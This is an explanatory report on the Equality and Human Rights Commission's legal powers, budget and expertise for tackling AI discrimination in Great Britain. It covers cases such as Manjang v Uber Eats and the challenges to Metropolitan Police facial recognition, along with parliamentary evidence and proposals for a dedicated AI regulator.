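# The Equality and Human Rights Commission's capacity to oversee AI discrimination, and its critics

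## What the Commission is and what powers it has over AI discrimination

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law in Great Britain. Parliament set it up through the Equality Act 2006, section 8 of which requires it to promote equality of opportunity, enforce the equality statutes and work towards eliminating unlawful discrimination. It is also a human rights body. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, gave evidence to *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), an inquiry by the Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR), which is made up of MPs and peers. She described the Commission as the national human rights institution for England and Wales and for Scottish matters reserved to Westminster. A separate Scottish commission handles devolved matters.

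The Commission's equality and human rights roles are based on different statutes. The Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination by employers, service providers and public bodies. The Human Rights Act 1998 applies only to public bodies, and the Commission has weaker powers to enforce it.

No new statute gave the Commission responsibility for AI. In a March 2023 white paper, the government declined to create an AI regulator and asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields. Local Government Lawyer summarised these as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Computer Weekly reported in *UK AI plans offer ‘inadequate’ human rights protection, says EHRC* that the Commission broadly supported the plan but objected that human rights appeared explicitly only under fairness. The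 Commission also objected that the government had left out regulators' own public sector equality duty, the legal duty of public bodies to consider equality when they make decisions. The government has continued to rely on existing law since the white paper. In evidence to the JCHR, published by UK Parliament, it started from the position that legal responsibility is the same whether a technology is AI or an old statistical method such as linear regression.

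The ordinary categories of discrimination apply to AI. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, one of nine traits that include race, sex, disability and age. An employer that sets an advertising system to show an engineering job only to men discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everyone that puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. It is unlawful unless the organisation can show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. If a delivery company makes every courier pass a face check, and the software fails more often on Black faces, the company would have to justify the check in this way.

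An AI system is more likely to be accused of indirect than direct discrimination, because even if a developer leaves race and sex out of the inputs, the model will still pick up data that correlate with them. The distinction between the two is not always clear. In 1990 the House of Lords held that free swimming for people of pension age was direct sex discrimination, because women then reached pension age five years before men. The distinction matters because an organisation cannot justify direct discrimination unless it is based on age.

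Many AI harms fall outside both categories. Stephenson gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights the example of the tax authority, HMRC, which used automated checks to find people claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the claimants had not left for good. Some had come home over the Irish land border, where the travel data missed them. Equality law covers this serious failure only if the errors fall more heavily on people with a particular protected characteristic.

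### The powers, in the order a case would use them

Suppose a retailer sifts job applications with an AI model bought from a software company, and the Commission hears that very few Black applicants get through. The enforcement part of the Equality Act 2006 sets out a series of steps the Commission can take, each with its own threshold.

The Commission could begin with an inquiry under section 16. It does not need to suspect anyone of wrongdoing, and the subject only has to relate to its equality or human rights duties, so it could examine AI hiring across the whole retail trade. It can require anyone, including the retailer and the software company, to provide information, documents and oral evidence. But it cannot use an inquiry to find that a named company broke the law. The inquiry ends in a report with recommendations, which the recipients must consider but may decline to follow.

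To pursue the retailer itself, the Commission must open an investigation under section 20, which requires it to suspect that the retailer may have committed an unlawful act. The suspicion can come from an inquiry but doesn't have to. The Commission has the same powers to compel evidence as in an inquiry, and it must give the retailer at least 28 days to comment on a draft report before making a finding against it. According to an archived EHRC page, the Commission has used section 20 to investigate the Metropolitan Police over discrimination against the force's own employees.

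Section 24A makes investigation easier in two ways that are useful in AI cases. The Commission does not have to know of an actual victim, and it can treat "making arrangements" to discriminate as an unlawful act. It could therefore investigate a retailer that had set its sift to exclude women, even if the sift had not yet run. That extension covers direct but not indirect discrimination, for which the retailer must have applied the rule. The Commission therefore could not investigate a model that merely produces lopsided results until it was in use.

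If the Commission is satisfied after its investigation that the retailer broke the law, it can issue an unlawful act notice under section 21. The notice can require the retailer to draw up an action plan to prevent a repeat. It can recommend particular steps, such as retraining the model or dropping it, but cannot order them. The retailer has six weeks to appeal. The Commission can reject a weak draft plan and ask the county court (in Scotland, the sheriff) to order a better one. For five years after the plan takes effect, the Commission can also ask the court to enforce it.

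The Commission cannot fine anyone for discrimination or award compensation to the rejected applicants. A retailer that disobeys the court's order without reasonable excuse commits an offence under section 22(9), and a criminal court can fine it. Withholding or falsifying evidence that the Commission has formally demanded is also an offence. By contrast, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

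The Commission can also settle with the retailer. Under section 23, if it thinks the retailer has broken the law, it can agree not to proceed in return for a binding promise to change. It can do this with or without an investigation, and the retailer makes no admission by agreeing. If the retailer breaks the agreement, section 24 lets the Commission ask the county court to enforce it. The same section lets the Commission seek an injunction against anyone it thinks likely to commit an unlawful act. This is the closest it has to a power to stop a system before it does harm, but the court decides whether to grant the injunction.

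The Commission can instead support a rejected applicant without acting against the retailer itself. Under section 28, it can provide legal advice, representation and help with a settlement to an individual who alleges a breach of the Equality Act 2010. The case must relate at least partly to that Act, and the help must normally stop if it no longer does. This help does not include the Commission's compulsory evidence powers, so the applicant depends on whatever the tribunal orders the retailer to disclose.

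Section 30 lets the Commission bring or join court cases that bear on its functions. In a judicial review, which challenges the lawfulness of a public body's conduct, it can rely on the Human Rights Act without being a victim itself, as long as someone is or would be a victim. But when it intervenes in someone else's case, the claimants choose the grounds.

The Commission can also assess under section 31 how well a public body has met the public sector equality duty, again without first suspecting a breach. If it thought a council using the system had failed to meet the duty, it could issue a section 32 notice requiring the council to comply and to give a written account within 28 days, and go to the High Court if the council ignored the notice. This power is limited because the duty governs how a body reaches a decision. A council that has looked properly at the risk of bias may comply with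 the duty and still buy the system.

### The Uber Eats courier

The Commission used section 28 to back its best-known AI case. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, could not log on to work for Uber Eats because the app's facial recognition check did not recognise him. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the software was worse at recognising Black faces, and that it was very hard for the courier to know where to turn, short of going to court. She said he could not have afforded to go to court without the Commission.

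The Commission gave a courier financial support for a race discrimination claim, *Manjang v Uber Eats UK*. The case ended in a settlement with no admission of liability, according to *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*, a talk by one of the Commission's solicitors (Ali-Adib, 2025). The settlement may have been a good result for the courier, but it did little as strategic litigation, meaning a case that a regulator supports in order to clarify the law for many people. No tribunal decided whether the face check was indirect discrimination, or whether Uber Eats could have justified it as a way to stop people sharing accounts. The case also left open how much statistical evidence a courier needs and whether the company that built the software bears any blame.

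Even a win might not have answered those questions for anyone else. Employment tribunal rulings don't bind other tribunals, so setting a precedent would have required an appeal, and the Commission cannot make a claimant refuse a settlement offer to pursue one. Ali-Adib says AI cases are rare in the British courts because of their risk and expense, the opacity of the systems, and cross-border supply chains.

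### Police facial recognition

Police use of live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passing faces and software compares them with a watchlist, has led to court judgments. The first important one was *Bridges* (2020), a case brought by a civil liberties campaigner against South Wales Police. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. Ali-Adib concludes from the case that public bodies must meet the duty as fully in a trial as in a full launch, and that a manufacturer's refusal to release information does not excuse them from it.

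Around 2022 the Commission was still "exploring how best to use its powers" on facial recognition, according to EHRC's *Equality watchdog takes action to address discrimination in use of artificial intelligence*. By August 2025 it had permission to intervene in a judicial review of the Metropolitan Police. The Commission believed the technology had potential value but that the Met's policy on it was incompatible with human rights law, Local Government Lawyer reported in *Met Police use of facial recognition technology must comply with human rights*.

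The claimants were Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the system matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, in breach of the rights to privacy, expression and assembly.

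In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court of Justice ruled against the claimants on 21 April 2026, finding that the policy, which the Met had revised after Thompson's stop, contained clear enough limits. The judges noted that the claimants had not brought a challenge under the public sector equality duty. On the arguments and evidence before them, they were not persuaded that concerns about discrimination made the policy unlawful. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls this a missed opportunity, since the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the point about race. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

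The Commission thus lost the human rights argument at first instance, and whether the Met has complied with its equality duty is still undecided. The Met plans to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), after a pilot in Croydon in which more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. The court had declined to consider permanent cameras, which it regarded as speculation. An assessment under section 31 could examine the equality question directly, however a claimant had framed the case.

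### Whether the powers are enough

In February 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked Stephenson about bias in AI. She said the problem was "less about powers", particularly under the Equality Act, and more about capacity. If the Commission sees signs that a system produces discriminatory outcomes, she said, "we can interrogate the data the system is based on".

Her claim looks right for organisations that use AI on people, because the statute lets the Commission reach the retailer's data through an investigation and the council's through an assessment. The weak point is the "if", since people often do not know that an algorithm was used to judge them, so complaints may never arrive. In law, the Commission can avoid this problem by opening an inquiry, which requires neither a complaint nor a suspicion. But it must still choose the right target and understand the information it receives,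 which depends largely on money and expertise.

The claim looks weaker on human rights. Investigations, unlawful act notices, agreements and funding for individuals all depend on a breach of equality law. If a breach is only of the Human Rights Act, the Commission can hold an inquiry or go to court. It could therefore believe that the Met's policy was unlawful but be unable to serve a notice on the Met. When David Isaac was chair, between 2016 and 2020, the Commission had already welcomed a JCHR recommendation to strengthen its powers to tackle human rights breaches. Stephenson herself confined the claim mainly to the Equality Act. When an MP asked whether the powers were enough to prevent harm from AI to human rights and equality, she replied that it depended on the area.

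The Commission also cannot approve or refuse an AI product before release. Baroness Chakrabarti raised this with the regulators at the same hearing, comparing AI with medicines, which no developed country allows onto the market without a specific regulator. Stephenson confirmed that the Commission has no such power. An injunction is a poor substitute, because the Commission would have to show a court that discrimination was likely when nobody had yet used the system and there were no results to measure. The Information Commissioner has no veto either, so the gap is in the British system as a whole, and it is one reason the JCHR later called for a new AI regulator.

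The Commission's power over developers is less certain. In November 2023 Anna Boaden, its director of policy and human rights, appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for the inquiry *Large language models* (2023). She said the Commission's remit covered the whole supply chain, subject to questions of jurisdiction. She later said that holding the developers of such models to account for bias was "untested for us at the moment", though the Commission did not think its powers were insufficient.

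That optimism needs qualifying, because the Equality Act 2010 regulates relationships, such as employer and applicant or service provider and customer. The company that built the retailer's model usually has no such relationship with the people the model rejects. The Act also covers anyone who knowingly helps another to discriminate, but a developer that never tested for bias can say it did not know. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the government said that developers too are subject to the equality legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in its final report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems". Both can be true, because a developer must obey the Act towards its own staff and customers but may owe nothing under it to a stranger whom its model rejects.

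Under *Bridges*, a public body that cannot get an answer from a supplier about bias risks breaching its own equality duty, so it has a reason to insist on one. Private buyers have no such duty. The barrister Louise Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights for *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) that the parties to contracts between businesses are left to work out for themselves what is reasonable.

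Boaden also complained to the Communications and Digital Committee in 2023 that "the burden is on the end user to prove discrimination", which she said was particularly hard with algorithms that even their makers may not understand. This description of the law is incomplete, because section 136 of the Equality Act 2010 splits the burden. The claimant must first prove facts from which the tribunal could conclude, in the absence of any other explanation, that discrimination took place (a prima facie case). The burden then shifts to the employer or service provider, which loses unless it proves that it did not discriminate.

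At the second stage, opacity works against the organisation, because not knowing why a model made a decision is no defence. Boaden's complaint has force at the first stage. A courier locked out by a face check at least knows that the check failed and can point to evidence about the software's error rates. Stephenson cited Home Office figures from November 2025 showing that the algorithm used with the police national database gave false matches for Black women in up to 9.9% of cases. A job applicant rejected by a model sees only the rejection, with no sign that a model was involved and no figures on how other applicants fared.

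Several reformers want to remove or shrink that first stage for AI. In May 2023 the Labour MP Mick Whitley introduced a bill that would have required employers to prove that their algorithms did not discriminate, Computer Weekly reported. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026), an academic submission, recommends a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination. The TUC, the trade unions' federation, would give the Commission a role. Under its *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, a tribunal weighing an employer's defence would have to consider whether the employer had followed the Commission's statutory guidance on auditing AI systems before using them for high-risk decisions.

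## Money, staff and technical expertise

Stephenson bases her claim that the Commission lacks capacity more than powers mainly on its budget. In 2012 a financial review concluded that the Commission needed £17.1 million a year to carry out its basic statutory functions. She told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the budget had stayed at that level since, apart from a small cost-of-living rise expected for 2026–27, and called this "a 35% cut over the last 10 years". Over the same period the Commission had taken on extra work, such as gender pay gap reporting.

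The Commission's budget has been almost frozen since 2023–24. According to the EHRC's *Annual report and accounts 2024-2025* (2025), the government gave it £17.10 million in 2023–24 and £17.50 million in 2024–25, and added £0.35 million in October 2024 to help with staff costs. The government then set the 2025–26 budget at £17.157 million, slightly more than in 2023–24.

The 35% figure is harder to support. If the cash budget has not changed, a 35% real cut means that prices have risen by 54% (1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54). The Commission used the Bank of England's inflation calculator, which is based on official consumer prices, to work out that its 2012 budget would be £24.2 million in 2024–25 money, a price rise of about 42%. The 2025–26 budget of £17.157 million is 29% below that, and another year of inflation at 3% or 4% would make the cut 31% or 32%. The 30% cut cited in 2023 requires a price rise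 of 43%, so it was a little high at the time but is about right now.

Using the retail prices index, which has risen faster, could produce a figure of 35%, but the Office for National Statistics discourages its use. Stephenson dated the freeze from 2012 but measured the cut over ten years, which leaves out several years of inflation and makes 35% even harder to reach. EHRC's *Strategic Plan 2025–28* says the budget has fallen since 2010. Going by the accounts, the Commission has lost about three-tenths of its purchasing power since 2012, or roughly £7 million a year. That is a serious loss because its starting budget was meant to cover only the basics, when AI was hardly part of its work.

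The Commission can redirect very little of its budget. It spent £17.27 million in 2024–25, 79% of it on staff and 17% on premises, IT and other corporate costs. The remaining £534,000 went on what the accounts call external spend, which covers translation, website improvements and the design of publications as well as barristers. Any large saving therefore has to come from staff. At the end of March 2025 the Commission employed 200 people, equivalent to 189 full-time posts, 14.5 fewer than a year earlier. About two-fifths of the staff bill went on support services, so not all of these people did regulatory work.

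Some of the Commission's staff shortage in 2024–25 came from how it managed an uncertain budget, and not simply from the budget's size. It spent £582,000 less than its revised budget allowed, an underspend slightly larger than its whole external spend. It had expected a £1 million shortfall on staff costs and responded by leaving posts empty. The new London office also cost less than planned, and the general election pushed some work into the following year. The Commission's caution about hiring was reasonable, since the next year's budget was lower than what it had just spent and employers' National Insurance was about to go up.

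### Who works on AI

The best public figure for AI staffing is more than three years old. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, Caulfield (2023) said that 20 to 25 people at the Commission spent part of their time considering how AI affected their area. She did not say how many staff worked wholly on AI, although that was part of the question. Apart from salaries, the Commission spent about £160,000 on AI work in 2022–23, less than 1% of its total spending.

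This is difficult to turn into a measure of expertise. If each of those people spent one day a week on AI, their time would equal four or five full-time posts. They could also all be lawyers and policy staff, who may know a great deal about discrimination but little about how to test a model.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, has far more technical staff than the Commission. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, said at the February 2026 hearing that it had around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The 60 specialists are equivalent to almost a third of the Commission's entire staff.

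The comparison with Ofcom is imperfect. Ofcom is far larger, and the industries it regulates pay for most of its work. It oversees an estimated 150,000 online services and has to understand how recommendation algorithms spread harmful content and whether age checks work. To show that a retailer's hiring model rejects Black applicants more often than white ones, the Commission needs the retailer's data and a competent statistician, not 60 machine learning specialists. The harder stage comes when the retailer argues that the model is a proportionate way of finding good staff and that no fairer version would work as well. To respond, the Commission needs someone who can examine the model and say what else the retailer could have built or bought. A few such people might be enough, but it's hard to see how the Commission could manage with none.

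The Information Commissioner is about to get a power that would ease this problem. William Malcolm, an executive director at the Information Commissioner's Office, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Data (Use and Access) Act will let the office require technical reports on AI systems, written by third parties and paid for by the provider. The Commission can also compel evidence, but it has to pay for any independent expert analysis itself. A similar power for the Commission would cost the government very little. It would also supply some of the capacity the Commission lacks, which complicates Stephenson's distinction between powers and capacity.

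The Commission may find expertise as difficult to keep as to buy. Staff turnover was 13.1% in 2024–25, and most of those who left took a promotion in the civil service. That rate is not alarming for an organisation of 200, but if only two or three people know how to audit an algorithm, one resignation could set the work back badly.

### Why expertise and litigation money limit each other

In November 2023 Boaden told the Communications and Digital Committee that the Commission found it hard to take targeted court cases on AI quickly, because of the cost and because it lacked technical legal expertise in-house. Each shortage makes the other worse. Even if the Commission could pay a barrister, without in-house expertise it might not recognise which complaint would make a good test case, or know what data to ask for before the time limit ran out. If it did identify the right case, it could not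 run it without the money.

An AI discrimination claim may need an expert witness as well as counsel, and in the higher courts the losing side usually pays the winner's costs. One long appeal could therefore take a large share of the Commission's £534,000 external spend. Settling or intervening in somebody else's case is cheaper and often sensible, but it means that few of the Commission's own cases reach judgment and its lawyers get little practice at arguing them.

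The Commission has shown that it can back dozens of individual claims when it sets money aside. In November 2021 it opened a fund for race discrimination cases, which received 82 applications and paid for 47 cases. It closed the fund to new applications in January 2024. People with a complaint about biased software can therefore no longer apply to it, though the Commission can still support individuals under its ordinary powers, as it did for the Uber Eats courier.

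### What the Commission promised and what it delivered

In September 2022 the EHRC made AI discrimination a major part of its three-year strategy. It also published guidance for public bodies and promised to monitor their use of AI. It planned to work with about 30 local authorities from October and report its first findings in early 2023. There was concern at the time that automated systems were wrongly flagging some families as likely benefit fraudsters.

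By June 2023 the Commission's research had found that some councils were using AI to look for benefit fraud and to estimate people's risk of homelessness. WiredGov's *AI safeguards 'inadequate', watchdog warns* (2023), which carries the Commission's statement, also reports some good practice and a lack of transparency about how the systems worked, which made it hard for councils to judge their effect on equality. But the monitoring had become a study of what councils needed to know, and the statement named no council and announced no enforcement.

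The follow-up was useful but slow. The Commission concluded that public bodies needed practical advice on buying AI, and designed its response during 2023–24. In England it brought together the Local Government Association, the Information Commissioner's Office, the government's technology department and others to write guidance. The Local Government Association published it in April 2025, two and a half years after the work with councils began. Publishing through the councils' own association was probably wise, as councils are more likely to read the guidance there. It also spared the Commission from having to keep the guidance up to date.

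The June 2023 statement, a response to the white paper, was mainly a request for money. Baroness Falkner, who then chaired the Commission, said it needed to boost its capability and scale up to deal with AI, and added, "We cannot do that without government funding." The government had in effect already refused ten days before, when Caulfield told Parliament that the Commission would receive the same cash as the year before and would have "limited flexibility" to put more resources into AI.

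Boaden was more cautious that November about what the Commission could do. She told the Communications and Digital Committee that AI was a new area of work for the Commission, with "a lot of will but not a huge amount of resource". Asked whether the job was achievable, she said yes, provided the Commission was structured and resourced in the right way. Stephen Almond of the Information Commissioner's Office told the same hearing that AI was not new to his organisation, which had been considering for some time how to regulate it under data protection law. The white paper's principles were the same for both regulators, despite their very different levels of experience with AI.

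In April 2024 the Commission published an update on how it would apply the white paper's principles. It said it would need extra resources to do this. Local Government Lawyer quoted it as saying, "As yet, government has not provided any additional resources". The Commission ruled out dedicated guidance on the principles and chose to incorporate them in its other work.

The Commission still produced guidance on AI. In September 2024 it published a ten-step guide to help public bodies in England assess the equality impact of their policies, including decisions to buy or use AI. It worked with the Information Commissioner's Office to revise its guidance on data protection and the public sector equality duty, adding examples of data that can stand in for a protected characteristic. In March 2025 it produced six discussion points for Scottish public bodies dealing with AI suppliers. It also advised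 the winners of the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a government-funded competition to find ways of reducing bias in AI, on how their methods fitted with equality law.

The Commission worked through other bodies on police facial recognition before it went to court. It told the College of Policing how to strengthen its draft guidance on data-driven technology. In November 2024 it asked the police inspectorate for an urgent inspection of forces' use of facial recognition, and the inspectorate's programme, published in March 2025, included a science and technology inspection that covered the subject. A consultation response costs very little, so this approach may prove to be some of the best value in the Commission's AI work if the inspection is thorough.

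There is little evidence that this work changed anything. The EHRC mostly cites praise from recipients of its guidance. The police inspectorate, for instance, called the ten-step guide one of the clearest it had seen. More than 60 people also attended a webinar on AI and equality impact assessments. None of this shows whether a council has rejected a biased system or bought a better one.

Stronger evidence comes from outside the Commission's AI work. The Commission reviewed 97 local authorities, about a quarter of the total, to see whether they were publishing the equality information and objectives that the law requires. Compliance appeared to have got much worse since its last review in 2012. Only about 16% of the authorities were doing well, and a quarter fell below expectations, some because they had almost no equality data on their staff or service users. The Commission then pursued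 the 25 worst performers, and the number failing to comply fell to zero.

A council that doesn't know the ethnic make-up of its service users cannot check whether an algorithm treats them fairly, even if it has good guidance on buying algorithms. Following up with named councils improved their paperwork, at least. The Commission could do the same with councils' AI systems, but a gap of more than ten years between general reviews suggests it would struggle to do so often.

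The Commission offered private employers much less. In June 2023 it said it was looking into how AI recruitment tools can lead to discrimination. The AI chapter of its 2024–25 report contains no guidance for private employers on the subject, and mentions recruitment only as one of the four fields covered by the Fairness Innovation Challenge. This omission is significant because private firms have no equality duty. The chapter also lists no new enforcement action on AI.

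The Commission's current plan, for 2025 to 2028, no longer gives AI its own heading. It divides the work into core regulation, quick responses to new risks, and longer programmes on complex problems. AI could fit under any of these, and the EHRC names it among the "significant new opportunities and threats". The work has continued, as the EHRC's intervention in the Metropolitan Police case in 2025 shows. But without a separate heading, outsiders will find it harder to see how much of the budget goes to AI.

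### What more money would buy

The government responded in early 2025 to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for spreading the use of AI across the country. According to Stephenson, it said in that response that it would talk to regulators about their future capacity before the next spending review. "That did not happen for us", she told the Joint Committee on Human Rights a year later. The Commission had brought up its budget with the government anyway.

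Stephenson told the committee that she would spend much of any extra resources on working with other regulators, so that all of them understood equality and human rights. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 UK regulators with remits that touch on AI, and helping them to spot discrimination is probably the cheapest way for a small body to extend its reach. But this only works where a capable regulator exists. Stephenson contrasted healthcare, which is well regulated, with social security, where the Commission would have to do more of the work itself. She also wanted to give criminal justice more attention and to look at how AI could benefit people, for example through assistive technology for disabled people.

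Lord Alton, who chairs the committee, asked her to write to him about what more the Commission could do and what it would cost. She agreed, but gave no figure at the hearing. The accounts allow a rough estimate. The Commission's staff cost a little over £70,000 per full-time post in 2024–25, so ten AI specialists would cost at least £700,000 a year, about 4% of its budget, and probably a good deal more given what they could earn elsewhere. The government could easily afford this, and the Commission could in principle fund it by dropping other work.

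But the Commission's other work is demanding. It is investigating whether the Department for Work and Pensions failed to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people in health assessments. Its recent consultation on a code of practice for service providers drew more than 50,000 responses, compared with about 500 for an earlier draft. Stephenson said that staff used AI to group the responses into themes for specialists to review, and that without it the task would have taken several years or cost several hundred thousand pounds. An unexpected job of that size could use up most of the money needed for an AI team.

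Tight budgets make it harder for the Commission to plan for staff and technical expertise. It received part of its 2024–25 funding halfway through the year, which is too late to plan the hiring of scarce specialists properly. Future Governance Forum's *Vital institutions 01* (2026), a think tank report that calls for major reforms to the Commission, lists austerity cuts among the causes of the Commission's difficulties.

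The government does provide some money for regulators' AI work. Malcolm said that the Information Commissioner's Office had received funding from the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit that tries to speed up the regulation of new technology, to explore how far it could expand its testing scheme for new products. Three weeks later, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the government had recently announced a broader AI capability fund through the same office to help regulators keep up. He did not say in that answer how much the fund was worth or who would get it, and he gave Ofcom as his example of a regulator with growing expertise.

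Narayan's evidence also suggests why the Commission might be overlooked. His department leads on AI policy and wants existing regulators to deal with AI, but the Cabinet Office funds the Commission. When Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked him whether every regulator had reviewed the gaps in its coverage of AI, he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he could not speak for those outside his department. On equality, he said "I hope that the equalities regulator looks at" the risks from AI. This division of responsibility could help to explain why the promised conversation never took place, though no witness said that it was the reason.

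## Outside assessments and the Commission's place among regulators

The Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom coordinate their digital work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The EHRC is not a member. Stephenson would spend much of any new money on working with other regulators, and being outside the forum may make that harder.

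Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the forum's members share what they know, hold joint events and run joint services for companies. They can also consult industry together, as they did recently on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). In September 2023 the government announced £2 million for the forum to build an AI and Digital Hub. Stephen Almond of the Information Commissioner's Office told the Communications and Digital Committee that a company with a question involving several regulators could put it to the hub and get one coordinated answer. The £2 million was about twelve times what the Commission spent on AI, apart from salaries, in 2022–23, though four regulators shared it.

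The hub was meant for companies such as a start-up selling software that sifts CVs. The start-up would need to know how to handle applicants' data lawfully and how to avoid discriminating against them. The Information Commissioner's Office could answer the data question with authority, but the four members would have to consult the Commission about discrimination or give a partial answer.

Breeze said the forum's terms of reference limit it to regulators with strong digital overlap. It began with three members and later added the Financial Conduct Authority. When the Labour MP Alex Sobel asked whether there were gaps in the membership, Breeze replied that four was "about right", partly because a larger group is harder to coordinate, but that the forum would add members if it found one. A forum of all 13 or more regulators with an interest in AI would be unwieldy, but size is a weak reason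 to leave out the Commission in particular, which Breeze himself classed with the Information Commissioner's Office as a regulator of the whole economy.

The Commission has not pressed to join the forum. In November 2023 Anna Boaden, its policy director, told the Communications and Digital Committee that being outside was not "a specific challenge", because the Commission and the forum cooperated well. She did not rule out a change of mind as the work developed. Earlier that year, according to WiredGov, the Commission had asked the government to fund the forum's members as well as itself. In 2026 Sobel put his question about membership to Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. Stephenson, sitting beside them, did not volunteer a view.

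The Commission has worked with the forum's members anyway. When the Information Commissioner's Office wrote guidance in 2023 on building fairness into AI systems, it knew that its position would affect how people read discrimination law. Almond said it therefore contacted the Commission at the start and made sure the guidance referred readers to the Commission's own. The forum also ran what Breeze called a "one-off project" with the Commission on fairness in AI. He said Ofcom's relationships with other regulators have "different intensities". Its closest is with the Information Commissioner's Office, and the two share an office.

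Both of these projects were about fairness, so the need to contact the Commission was obvious. Discrimination can also arise in work that isn't labelled as being about fairness. For example, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office cooperate closely on online age checks, and software that estimates age from a face may be less accurate for some ethnic groups. The Commission would probably hear about such work early if it were a member of the forum, but as an outsider it depends on somebody thinking to contact it. Full membership would take up staff time that the Commission can hardly spare, so a standing invitation to the forum's AI work might be the better option.

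### What the Ada Lovelace Institute found

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, assessed the white paper's approach in July 2023. It found that large parts of the economy had no regulator or only partial coverage, and that existing regulators lacked the powers and resources they needed. Michael Birtwistle, its associate director for law and policy, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that the UK regulates AI "only incidentally and not well". Outside safety fields such as medicine, very few rules apply to developing, hosting, selling or buying AI. He also said that many of the areas where AI affects people most have no regulator, and gave employment, recruitment, benefits and tax administration as examples.

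That last claim needs qualifying, because the Commission's remit covers discrimination in all of those areas. The areas do lack a body that routinely supervises them, as the medicines regulator supervises drug makers. The Commission can act if a hiring model discriminates, but not if it is equally bad at judging everyone. Without a specialist regulator, the Commission also has no partner that already knows the industry and receives complaints about it.

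Birtwistle named the Commission only once, saying it had stated that its funding limited its ability to respond to AI. His evidence repeats the Commission's own account and does not independently confirm it. His other criticisms concerned regulators in general, as did those of Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, who told the same hearing that sector regulators lack the skills to regulate AI.

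Birtwistle's evidence on redress is more relevant to the Commission, though he did not connect the two. A legal analysis that the institute commissioned from the agency AWO found that the mechanisms for exercising data and human rights would fail most people in most cases. Claims are expensive and unlikely to succeed. Birtwistle expected the problem to grow because the Data (Use and Access) Act lets organisations make automated decisions about people in more circumstances. The Commission can fund claims, as it did for the Uber Eats courier, but only for a small fraction of the people who might need it.

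Birtwistle also said that the government dropped algorithmic bias from the stated agenda of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, when it narrowed the institute's focus from safety to security. The institute is one of the government's main answers to the shortage of expertise. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it adds technical depth to the work of regulators, and mentioned its contacts with Ofcom. The Commission can expect less help of that kind if the institute no longer studies bias.

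Birtwistle recommended making the companies that build AI manage its risks and giving existing regulators more resources and power. Neither recommendation requires a new regulator. He also cited polling in which 72% of people said regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten points from two years earlier. This is good evidence that people want regulation, but it does not settle who should regulate.

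### The parliamentary case for a single regulator

In its report of 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It said that many regulators deal with some AI harms but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", and that as a result some people will suffer harm without any way to get redress. It listed fragmentation, resourcing, technical expertise and individual redress among the problems with existing protections. In its summary, the committee criticised the system as a whole and did not single out the Commission.

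The government's search for gaps supports the complaint about fragmentation. In 2023 Boaden told the Communications and Digital Committee that the Commission had not identified any gaps between regulators. Almond was looking to the government for a "central risk function", a team that would find the risks no regulator covered and work out what to do about them. In the same year a Commons committee asked for a full analysis of the gaps. In February 2026, almost three years after the white paper, Chi Onwurah, the chair of that committee's successor, asked Narayan, the minister for AI, whether anyone had completed one. He said he had "not seen a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'"

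The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations. The Bill would set out broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice. It would place heavier duties on riskier systems and ban some uses, such as inferring people's emotions. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them.

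Several of these proposals would help the Commission even if another body enforced them. Developers would have to carry out due diligence on high-risk systems. This would address a weakness in the Equality Act, under which developers may have no duty to people rejected using their models. Organisations using AI for decisions with significant effects would have to disclose it and explain the system's purpose, so a rejected job applicant would at least know that there was a model they could complain about. If the Commission investigated the employer, it could ask for the developer's risk assessment instead of working out from scratch how the system had been tested.

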